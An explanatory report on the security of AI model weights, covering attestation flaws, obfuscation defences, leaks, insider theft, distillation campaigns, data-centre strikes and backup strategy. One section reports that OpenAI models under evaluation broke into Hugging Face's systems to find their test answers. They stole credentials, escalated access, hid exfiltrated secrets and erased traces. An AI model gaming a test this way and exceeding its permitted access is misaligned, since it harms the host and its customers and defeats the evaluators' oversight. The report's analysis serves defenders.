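Chip makers can often fix the flaws that software attacks exploit by updating the firmware, as Gu and colleagues note about earlier attacks on AMD's and Intel's systems. Attestations identify the firmware version, so the owner's key service can refuse machines that lack the update. This works only if somebody keeps the list of acceptable versions current. Even then, an attacker who can forge attestations on an unpatched machine may be able to claim a newer version.

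The connection that delivers the key can fail even when the chips work properly. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could let a customer check a genuine protected machine but divert the encrypted connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected products including Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp. A model's owner could face the same problem when releasing the model's key, since a correct attestation would not prove that the key was going to the machine that produced the attestation.

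Intel announced in October 2026 that it would stop including SGX after its upcoming Diamond Rapids server processors and focus on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that the plans for TDX include trusted input and output, which lets devices such as GPUs join the protected area more directly. This could reduce the slowdown, but protecting the connection to a GPU does not by itself fix the encryption of main memory.

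### CloakLM and the Weight Custody Manifest

CloakLM, the system that Jain and colleagues propose, tries to make a raw copy of GPU memory less useful. It is software and needs no special chips. It does three things:

- It limits and shapes traffic on the PCIe connection, so that an eavesdropper captures less.
- It shuffles weights within and between the model's layers.
- It scatters the pieces across the GPU's physical memory, while the serving program continues to see them in the right order.

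Jain and colleagues cite Hermes, an earlier attack that rebuilt a model exactly from PCIe traffic alone. CloakLM is meant to break the regular patterns that make such attacks easy. They report that language models from the LLaMA and Qwen families ran at nearly their normal speed with CloakLM.

CloakLM does not encrypt the weights, and Jain and colleagues describe its purpose as "cost imposition, not secrecy". If the software cut the 140 GB model into 2 MB pieces, a thief would have 70,000 pieces in an unknown order, each still containing the original numbers. If the model were a customised version of a public one, the thief could probably match many pieces to the public original.

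CloakLM offers no protection against someone who controls the hypervisor or can read the list of where the model's pieces are stored, so it cannot replace confidential computing as a defence against the host. The two could work together, with confidential computing guarding the software and connections and CloakLM making a physical capture of GPU memory harder to use.

OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential-computing software, has proposed a Weight Custody Manifest. Its public demonstration used invented attestation data instead of statements signed by real chips. Such a test can show that the checking software follows its own rules, but not that the evidence from a real machine is trustworthy. TEE.fail and DDRop attacked that evidence by producing false statements with valid signatures. A trial on real chips would show whether the scheme works in practice, but even a successful one would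 not remove this weakness.

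## Recorded thefts, leaks and intrusions

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, usually against their own models. Far fewer real attacks on stored models are on public record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although it mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, such as an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. A year later, no confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights appears to have become public, but an unusually detailed account of an intrusion at a major model host did appear in 2026.

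### Weights that became public

Whether the record is empty depends on what counts as confirmed. In October 2022 NovelAI, a small company whose models generate stories and images, announced that someone had broken into its repositories on GitHub, a third-party code host. Files that appeared to include the weights of its image model were soon circulating online. NovelAI's announcement referred to software and source code, not weights, which may be why Bengio and colleagues did not count the breach, though they may also have had larger developers in mind. The breach is still probably the clearest example of someone stealing weights from a third-party host.

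The two best-known cases were leaks by people with legitimate access. In the first, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall those people had already downloaded. The largest model takes up 130 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so its size did little to prevent copying.

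In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an older Mistral model. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had helped to trace the leak, but Brown and colleagues' forensic watermarks could be useful in such cases.

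Encryption at rest and egress limits would not have prevented either leak, because the owners themselves had sent out the files. A host that can read a customer's weights is in much the same position as Mistral's customer. It holds a copy it has promised not to share, and any employee who can read that copy could leak it.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which stores private as well as public models and datasets, and spent about two and a half days inside. They were apparently looking for the answers to their test. The main sources are Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, and its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July.

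The Hugging Face intrusion began with a malicious dataset. The company's machines process the datasets that users upload, so they routinely open files written by strangers. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT company noze, explains that the dataset's settings directed the processing software to files on Hugging Face's own machine instead of to a web address. The software checked web addresses against an approved list but did not check local files, so the intruders could read passwords and tokens without running any code. They later used a second flaw to make the software run text from a dataset's settings as a program.

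From there, the intruders took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for the cloud and for clusters of machines, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. They mostly used credentials rather than further software flaws. The credentials noze lists include a key to the company's private network and a signing key that let the intruders issue their own valid passes. The most powerful credential belonged to a shared account that had full administrative rights over several clusters because of an old configuration mistake.

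The route used in the 2026 intrusion resembles the one Wiz found at Hugging Face in 2024. In both cases, a user's upload gave access to a machine whose credentials granted far more permissions than its task required. Hugging Face fixed the flaws Wiz reported, but according to noze, it did not block containers throughout the cluster from reaching the metadata service, which issues such credentials, until after the 2026 intrusion.

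The intruders also worked quickly, taking about one action every 18 seconds from 11 July onwards. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from the whole campaign, which began elsewhere on 9 July, and about 12,700 of them date from 11 July or later. Several security tools raised alerts, but the company's systems did not combine them or rate them as urgent enough. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on Monday 13 July. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

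According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the intruders accessed five customers' datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with the test, an internal database, a few source-code repositories and a stored object containing 136 keys. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other operations on stores of credentials and keys. The intruders also gained permission to change source code, which could have let them tamper with software that many other companies use.

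### How Hugging Face looked for tampering

Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had altered public models, datasets or applications. It also looked for changes to its own software and internal data. The table lists the findings that noze and Dubach reported, along with what each check could have missed.

| What Hugging Face examined | What it found | What could still have happened |
|---|---|---|
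| Changes, branches and automated workflows in its source code | Nothing unauthorised | Intruders read or copied the code |
| Hashes of published container images and software packages | All matched the expected values | Changes to files without a trusted reference hash |
| Network flow logs, which record how much data machines exchanged | No bulk copying of the internal database | Theft of small amounts, or by a route that the logs did not cover |
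| Database activity from the machines examined | Nothing written | Writes from another machine |

The hashes are the strongest of these checks, provided the intruders could not also replace the reference values. This was a concern because they had write permissions. An owner in the same position would want to store the reference hashes in a system that the stolen credentials could not open.

Evidence about copying is weaker. noze concludes that the flow logs "rule out" bulk extraction, but Dubach points out that this does not mean that nothing was taken. Dubach's reading is safer, because copying a 140 GB model would probably stand out in network traffic records, while 136 keys of 256 bits each would take up little more than 4 KB.

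The intruders compressed and scrambled the data they sent, often through ordinary public websites, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered. The investigators found the rest after working out how the data had been scrambled. Stopping at the first search could have left most of the stolen credentials in use. The intruders also did some cleaning up on their last day, so the total of 17,600 actions may be incomplete.

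Investigating the attack could have exposed the credentials again, because the attack records contained them. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the records with commercial AI services, which rejected the requests because the records looked like an attack. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials from passing to another company.

Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, but the published findings are its own. As of 16 August, Dubach had found no public results from an independent assessment. The findings also changed. The first disclosure mentioned "internal datasets", the later reconstruction identified five datasets that belonged to customers, and Hugging Face subsequently corrected its description of how long the intrusion had lasted. The company published embarrassing details, such as the shared account's excessive rights,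 which makes its findings more credible, but it could report only what its logs had recorded.

Anyone who recorded a model's hash before 9 July can check whether the file has changed by downloading it again and comparing hashes. This check can't detect theft, because copying a file doesn't change it, so the owner of a private model must rely on Hugging Face's logs. Hugging Face advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

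### Employees at Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, already had access to the files he stole. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began to set up another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

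The stolen information covered the chips, network cards and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large models, but the charges did not concern model weights. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

An egress limit designed to slow the theft of weights would hardly have affected him. At 500 words a page, 2,000 pages of plain text come to about 6 MB, less than a twenty-thousandth of the size of the 140 GB model. Drawings would make the files larger, but probably not enough to matter. The case fits Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' warning that knowledge of how to build models is harder to contain than the models themselves.

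A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government. The judge upheld the trade-secret convictions.

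Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding, the engineer, was sentenced on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, which also covers US sanctions against his business network. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that five organisations were sanctioned.

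The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description helped Ding in court, but it should worry model owners because he still copied files for about 11 months at one of the world's largest technology companies, and a better organised insider might have been harder to catch.

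A court has not yet decided the other recent case. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI determined that the recorder had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted. The complaint alleges that an OpenAI engineer with no authority to enter the room planted it, and that security staff later found a similar device in the engineer's bag.

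The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October. The charge is unproven, and the engineer is presumed innocent unless convicted, as Kanchwala notes.

Prosecutors allege that the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). If so, the storage controls described in earlier sections were irrelevant, because the information was spoken aloud. Research plans discussed in such conversations may also exist in documents on a cloud drive, where the owner can at least log who opens them.

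### Copying or using a model without taking its files

A competitor can also imitate a stronger model by asking it questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Companies legitimately distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but most AI companies forbid customers from using the answers to train a rival model.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA in accusing Chinese companies of extracting outputs on an industrial scale from US models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, reports that their advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

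The advisory followed similar accusations earlier in the year. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described such campaigns in February. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts to avoid detection.

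Anthropic's figures suggest why such campaigns are hard to stop. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy legitimate user could also reach. If every answer were a 500-word page, all 16 million would total about 48 GB of text, a third of the size of the 140 GB model. An egress limit would still let them through, because the service exists to send such answers. Spreading the requests over accounts and platforms, as CyberScoop reports the Chinese companies did, makes each account look more ordinary.

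A competitor that steals a model's weights can run the model the same day, whereas one that distils it gets only examples of what the model does, and still needs a model of its own, enough chips and competent engineers. The result may be good at the tasks in the examples and much worse at others. Nevo and colleagues included such imitation among their 38 ways to steal a model, but it needs no break-in, so encrypting the files or checking their hashes does nothing to prevent it. The owner has to look for suspicious customers instead.

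The evidence for these campaigns comes from the agencies and from competitors of the accused firms, and it is unclear how much the answers improved the Chinese models. But the basic method is well understood and the accusations are specific. A hospital model that only staff can query faces much less of this risk than a public chatbot.

Other attackers use a model without copying it. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an AI agent that takes over models left exposed on the internet and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The owner keeps the files but pays for the attacker's computing. An owner who checks only for copied or altered weights would miss this until the bill arrived.

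### Why so few cases are known

A theft becomes public only if someone notices it and discloses it. Theft is hard to notice when the original file stays in place. The leaks of NovelAI's weights, LLaMA and miqu became known because someone posted the files online. A thief who kept the model private would not have left that evidence.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how little an empty record can prove. If each theft has a chance q of becoming public, and the thefts are independent, the chance that n thefts produce no public case at all is

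(1 − q)^n

The table gives this chance for a few invented values of q, since nobody knows the real one.

| Chance that a theft becomes public | After 1 theft | After 5 thefts | After 20 thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | Under 0.001% |

The absence of recorded thefts would be good evidence that there had been very few if half of all thefts became public. But if only one in 20 did, even 20 thefts could easily have gone unreported. The lower rate seems more realistic for thefts by leading states, since national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that few top state attacks become public.

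Companies do not always disclose intrusions to the public. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The breach became public only because people told the newspaper about it.

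If criminals often stole leading models and sold or published them, copies would probably have turned up by now, as LLaMA did within about a week. The lack of known thefts is much weaker evidence against a state secretly using a stolen model. Distillation makes such theft harder to recognise, because a rival's model that answers suspiciously like Claude may have learned from Claude's answers instead of containing its weights. Distillation may also be one reason for the lack of known thefts, since a company that can learn enough through queries has less reason to risk a break-in.

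The public cases involved ordinary weaknesses: a trusted recipient who shared a file, an employee who copied documents, and an account with too many rights. None is known to have involved flipped bits in GPU memory or a device attached to a server's memory. This supports the experts' view that credentials and insiders deserve attention first. But attacks that use credentials or insiders are also easier to notice, so the record probably understates the use of methods that are harder to detect.

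A model's owner can learn more from its own logs than from the public record. If it logs every read of the weights in a system that an intruder cannot edit, and someone investigates any unexplained reads, a year without an alarm is meaningful evidence that the weights were not stolen. This covers only the logged copies, and a host may keep others, such as the second copy that Google's serving platform makes.

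## Attacks, fires and equipment theft at data centres

If a fire or attack destroys the only copy of a model, encryption, signatures and egress limits cannot recover it. Most known losses of this kind were accidents until March 2026, when Iranian drones struck AWS data centres. According to Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, these were probably the first air strikes deliberately aimed at data centres.

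### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The first strike on a data centre came on 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes AWS as reporting that "objects" had struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), causing "sparks and fire". Firefighters cut power to the building and its generators, which also shut down machines that the impact had not damaged. Drones also hit a second site in the UAE directly, and another drone struck close to a site in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, power failures and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

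Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces AWS's status updates from those days. The failing services included virtual machines, databases and bucket storage, as well as the control panel and command-line tools that customers needed to move their data out. Tom's Hardware reports disruptions at three large UAE banks, two payments firms and the delivery company Careem.

AWS's updates on the damage grew worse over time. On 2 March it expected recovery in Bahrain to take "many hours", and a few hours later "at least a day". On 30 April it still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and had suspended billing there, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*. On 15 September it announced that some customer data was permanently lost, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*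 (2026).

| Date in 2026 | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 March | Two of three groups of data centres badly impaired | One of three groups loses power |
| April | AWS expects repairs to take several months | A second group fails, and the whole region goes offline |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on data held only in one group and keeps working on the other two | AWS gives up on all data held only in Bahrain |

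AWS changed its advice to customers in Bahrain as its forecasts changed. Early on 2 March it told them to use the undamaged data centres there. By that evening it suggested copying data out of the region, and the next day it strongly recommended leaving. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) reports that the software company moved its services to Bahrain's healthy data centres on 2 March. The whole region went offline a month later, but customers who had copied their data elsewhere by then kept it.

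Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes AWS as saying that most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. In the quoted statements, AWS does not say how many customers lost data or how much, and none of these accounts lists an AI model among the losses. AWS reportedly gave customers $150 million in credits after the first strikes, which would pay for new storage but could not recover lost files.

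### Why a second zone was not enough

AWS groups its data centres into regions. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that each region contains at least three "availability zones", which are physically separate but no more than 100 km apart. A zone consists of one or more data centres, usually with their own power and network connections. Because the zones are close together, software can update copies in several of them almost instantly. Many customers therefore treat the other zones in a region as their backup.

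The arrangement works well against a fire or a power cut in one zone. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, it failed during the strikes because they disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once.

Losing two zones can destroy a file even if the third is untouched, because providers don't have to keep a full copy in each. A provider could split the 140 GB model into two 70 GB halves and calculate a third piece whose bits are 1 where the halves differ and 0 where they match. With one piece in each zone, the provider could rebuild the model after losing any one zone, but not after losing two. The three pieces take up 210 GB, compared with 420 GB for three full copies. Real systems use more pieces, with a similar limit on how many they can lose.

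AWS's explanation is consistent with this. The company said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to an Ars Technica article excerpted in Slashdot's *Iran Strikes On Amazon Data Centers Caused Permanent Loss of Customer Data* (2026).

Customers' losses depended on the kind of storage they had used. A virtual machine's disk volume normally exists in only one zone. AWS said after an earlier power failure that it copies such volumes to several servers in the same zone, and that a few volumes were lost when both servers holding them failed. A standard AWS bucket stores its files across at least three zones.

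| Where the only copies were | Outcome in the UAE by September | Outcome in Bahrain by September |
|---|---|---|
| Disk volume in the worst-hit zone | Lost | Lost |
| Disk volume in another zone | Recovery continuing | Lost |
| Standard bucket | Recovery continuing | Lost |

A copy in another region would have survived if that region was far enough away. AWS's UAE and Bahrain regions are in different countries, yet the same war damaged both within two days. AWS suggested moving data to the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific. Some customers may not have been allowed to, because laws or contracts can require data to stay in one country.

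Regions can also fail without physical damage. Uptime Institute (2025), which studies data-centre reliability, describes an outage in which a software fault took down an entire AWS region. The data survived because the fault was in software, but the zones failed despite having separate buildings and power supplies.

### The fires in Strasbourg and Daejeon

On 10 March 2021 an accidental fire destroyed one of the four data centres that the French cloud company OVHcloud ran on a single site in Strasbourg, and damaged a second. The company had to switch off the other two. The destroyed building had no automatic fire extinguishers.

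Some OVHcloud customers had paid for backups that burned along with the originals. In 2023 a French commercial court ordered OVHcloud to compensate one of them, whose contract had promised a physically isolated backup. The customer had kept a backup, as most advice recommends, but still lost its data because it could not see where OVHcloud had stored the copy.

On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were preparing to move the centre's backup power supply. The fire burned for about 22 hours and destroyed 96 systems, and officials shut down hundreds more. One of the affected systems had no backup outside the centre.

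One of the 96 was G-Drive, which held 858 TB of work files for about 125,000 civil servants. Officials said the system was too large and too slow to back up outside the building. Some departments had told staff to keep their documents only on G-Drive, partly for security. That rule meant files could leak from fewer places, but it also meant many employees had no copy of their own.

### What this means for checkpoints

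A model's size is a poor reason not to back it up. The 980 GB checkpoint was nearly 900 times smaller than G-Drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it to another continent in a little over two hours.

Suppose a training run lasts 90 days and its owner sends a checkpoint to a distant region once a day. If the data centre burned down, the owner would lose at most about 26 hours of computing, which is the 24 hours between checkpoints plus the two hours it takes to send one. An owner with no distant copy could lose all 90 days, or $4.3 million of computing on 1,000 GPUs at an assumed $2 an hour each. Sending 90 checkpoints at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte would cost less than $1,800.

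Saving to a disk inside the training machine, as in *FlashNext-RL*, is still sensible for recovering from ordinary crashes. Copies to a distant site can be less frequent, because fires that destroy a building are far rarer than program crashes.

To resume training from a checkpoint, the owner also needs the code, the training data, the decryption key and new GPUs. AWS's key service keeps a key in one region unless the customer arranges otherwise, so a customer could have an intact encrypted backup in Europe but lose the only key to it in Bahrain. An executive at an AWS partner company told Haranas that few people realise how scarce computing capacity is. The only convincing test of a backup is to restore a model from it in another region.

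Automatic copying to a second region is not a complete backup, because if an intruder overwrites the model with a backdoored version, the service will copy that version too. The owner needs older versions that nobody can change or delete for a set period, along with their hashes.

### Theft of data-centre equipment

Criminals also steal AI hardware. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, summarises an NBC investigation that put losses from thefts in transit at over $100 million since June 2026. In one case, a driver rammed the unmarked police car escorting a trailer to a data-centre campus in Georgia. The trailer was found a few days later without its $13 million of equipment. In another, a $10 million server rack bound for Texas disappeared after a similar collision, and somebody had manipulated its GPS tracker.

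Estimates of the total value of stolen AI hardware differ. A few very large shipments account for much of the money, so the totals depend heavily on which cases and months are counted. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, puts AI hardware theft at $150 million. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* mentions one theft of $38 million in Reno, Nevada. TechSpot reports that the number of cargo thefts of all kinds recorded by the tracking company CargoNet fell 26% in a year, while the value of the stolen goods more than doubled.

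None of these reports mentions stolen model data, and the equipment probably held none. The thieves mostly robbed trucks carrying new equipment to construction sites, before anyone could have loaded a model onto it. One load in April consisted of 34,560 optical cables and 96 network switch modules. The thieves apparently wanted to resell the hardware. The harm to a model's owner is indirect, since a host that loses a shipment may open its data centre late. Verisk, CargoNet's parent company, warns that such disruption can cost several times more than the stolen goods (Fortune, 2026).

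Recovered or resold equipment could also be a risk because anyone who had it for a few days could have altered its firmware or fitted a memory module with a hidden probe. There is no sign that these thieves did so, but a host would be wise to inspect recovered servers closely before putting customers' models on them.

Used equipment is a more likely source of leaked weights. Hosts send servers away for repair, replace failed drives and sell old machines. GPU memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but a server's own drives may still hold a checkpoint or a temporary copy of the weights. The US bank Morgan Stanley hired a moving company to dispose of thousands of drives and servers, although the company had no experience of destroying data. Some were later sold in an online auction with customers' data still on them. In 2022 the bank agreed to pay $35 million to settle a regulator's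 charges.

Encrypting drives limits the harm from theft if the key is stored elsewhere. However, a thief who takes the whole server may still be able to read the drives if the server unlocks them automatically when it starts. A safer design is for the server to request the key from a service in another building, which can refuse the request once someone reports the theft.

Encryption also makes drives easier to dispose of. Overwriting a 20 TB hard drive at 250 MB a second takes about 22 hours, and overwriting a solid-state drive can miss spare areas that ordinary software cannot reach. If the drive has always encrypted its contents, the host can instead destroy the key, which is usually only 32 bytes long. This works only if no copy of the key survives. Many hosts also shred old drives. Cloud customers cannot watch this happen, but a customer that controls its own key can delete it, which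 makes every remaining copy of the encrypted data unreadable.

### Sabotage by states

Iran was already at war when it attacked AWS, and its Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted Amazon for supporting the US military. Kahn reports that the US military ran Anthropic's Claude on AWS for some intelligence work, but it is not known whether the strikes affected any military computing.

States might also attack AI projects in peacetime to stop a rival from getting ahead. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state with AI far more capable than anyone else's might dominate its rivals or lose control of the AI. Either outcome could threaten the rivals' survival, so they would have strong reasons to act before the project succeeded.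 They could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this threat could keep the peace. If every government expects rivals to disable any attempt at dominance, none has much to gain from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already roughly describes the situation between the major powers. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and let each other see some of what happens inside them.

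Critics include the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. Much of the debate is about whether a government could tell when to strike. A breakthrough in AI may be a few lines of code, which is harder to see than a missile launch. A government might miss the signs and act too late, or be too suspicious and start a war over an ordinary product. The threat may not be believable, because bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would invite retaliation. It could also encourage governments to hide their projects or bury them underground.

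Backups are another problem for the theory, because destroying a data centre does not destroy a model whose checkpoint is also stored elsewhere. The developer could resume training once it had enough computers. A supporter could answer that chips and power are scarce, and that repeated sabotage would delay a project long enough to matter. This is plausible for the largest training runs, which few sites can accommodate.

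The strikes on AWS are only weak evidence in this debate. They show that a government will attack commercial data centres and that the damage can last more than six months. But Iran was retaliating, not trying to stop a particular AI project, and the strikes have not obviously discouraged investment. AWS says it remains committed to customers in both countries, and Haranas reports that Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly on infrastructure.

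*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government, concluded that cheap attacks could disable leading American data centres for months. The weak points were, broadly, supporting equipment such as power and cooling, parts that take a long time to replace, and reliance on Chinese suppliers. The report draws on about a year of interviews with data-centre operators, national security officials and staff of AI companies, and on a visit to a large technology company's data centre with former members of US special forces.

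They estimate that an attack costing $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because the published version leaves out the details and most of the interviewees are anonymous. The general point that limited damage can shut down a data centre is easier to accept. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, as saying that knocking out some of the cooling units can take a data centre fully offline. Chan notes that the guards, fences and cameras that keep out intruders do not stop missiles.

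A state's attack on a data centre can harm model owners it was not aimed at. The banks and delivery firms that lost service in the UAE shared buildings with the customers Iran cared about. A hospital that kept its only copy of a diagnostic model in the Bahrain region would have lost it. Tenants in a public cloud usually cannot find out who shares their building, but they can choose a region with a lower risk of war.

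### How many copies to keep

The trade-off between loss and theft depends on the number of copies. Suppose that a model's owner keeps a copy at each of n sites. Each site has a chance d of destroying its copy in a given year and a chance t of leaking it. If the sites are independent, then

chance of losing every copy = d^n

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − t)^n

The table gives the results when d and t are both 1%.

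| Copies | Chance of losing every copy | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

A second copy makes total loss 100 times less likely but nearly doubles the chance of theft. If losing the model would cost L and its theft would cost S, the second copy reduces the expected cost of loss by 0.99% of L and raises the expected cost of theft by 0.99% of S, so it is worth having if L is larger than S. A third copy reduces the expected cost of loss by only another 0.0099% of L but raises the expected cost of theft by another 0.98% of S, so it is worth having only if L is at least 99 times S.

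L is probably larger for a hospital whose model would take a year to rebuild but would interest few thieves. A frontier developer may fear theft more, but could hardly accept a 1% yearly chance of losing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. If the weights are already public, theft does no harm, so the owner can keep as many copies as it likes.

Failures at real sites are not independent, because a single war, flood, power grid failure, faulty software update or stolen administrator's password can affect several sites. If there is a 0.1% yearly chance of an event that destroys every copy at once, two copies have about a 0.11% chance of total loss, 11 times the figure in the table. A third copy exposed to the same event reduces this only to 0.10%, and adding more such copies cannot reduce it further. A copy on another continent, with a different host and administrator,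 therefore gives more protection than several in the same region.

If one password opens both copies of a model, the second copy adds little to the risk of theft, because an intruder with the password can steal the model from either. However, the same intruder could also delete both copies. Keeping them in separate accounts makes that loss much less likely, though this adds a second set of credentials to protect.

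The table assumes that an owner who loses one copy does not replace it for the rest of the year. If the owner always replaces it within a week, the chance of total loss falls from 0.01% to about 0.0004%, because two independent disasters would have to occur within seven days of each other.

Encryption considerably improves the trade-off between loss and theft for a copy that nobody needs to run. An owner who encrypts the backup before uploading it mainly has to avoid losing or leaking the key, which is much smaller than the backup. Secret sharing, a technique the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, can split a key into three pieces so that any two rebuild it and one alone reveals nothing. If each piece has a 1% yearly chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen, independently of the others, the owner has about a 0.03% chance of losing the key and the same chance of having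 it stolen. A single key kept in one place would have a 1% chance of each.

This does not protect the running copy, which still has its own 1% chance of theft. Some owners may also find even a split key too risky. RAND's rule against key recovery at SL5 makes sense only if the owner would rather lose the model than let a hostile state get it.

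## What official guidance, law and companies' own accounts say about protection

Governments now recommend most of the defences described so far, and a few laws require the largest developers to use some of them. Companies also promise protections in their own policies, but it is harder to establish whether they keep those promises, because each company is usually the main judge of its own security.

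### Government guidance

Some of the most specific advice on stored weights is in NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to:

- let only a small group of privileged users reach the weights, and require two people for each access
- encrypt the weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them
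- keep a hash and an encrypted copy of every release, with the keys in a different place from the copies
- isolate the storage that holds the weights and switch off hardware connections it does not need
- hire outside experts to attack the system before it goes into use

The agencies also suggest storing the weights themselves in a hardware security module (HSM). Makers design these devices for keys of a few dozen bytes, so the practical option for a 140 GB model is to keep the encrypted file elsewhere and only the key in the HSM.

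The paper is mainly for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud, but most of its advice also applies to a hospital that rents space in a public cloud.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), from the same agencies except Canada's, covers the data used to train and run models. It recommends recording every change to a dataset in a log that nobody can rewrite, and having whoever makes the change sign the new version with a digital signature that a future quantum computer could not forge. It also advises treating a model's output as just as sensitive as its input, so an answer based on a patient's scan needs the same protection as the scan.

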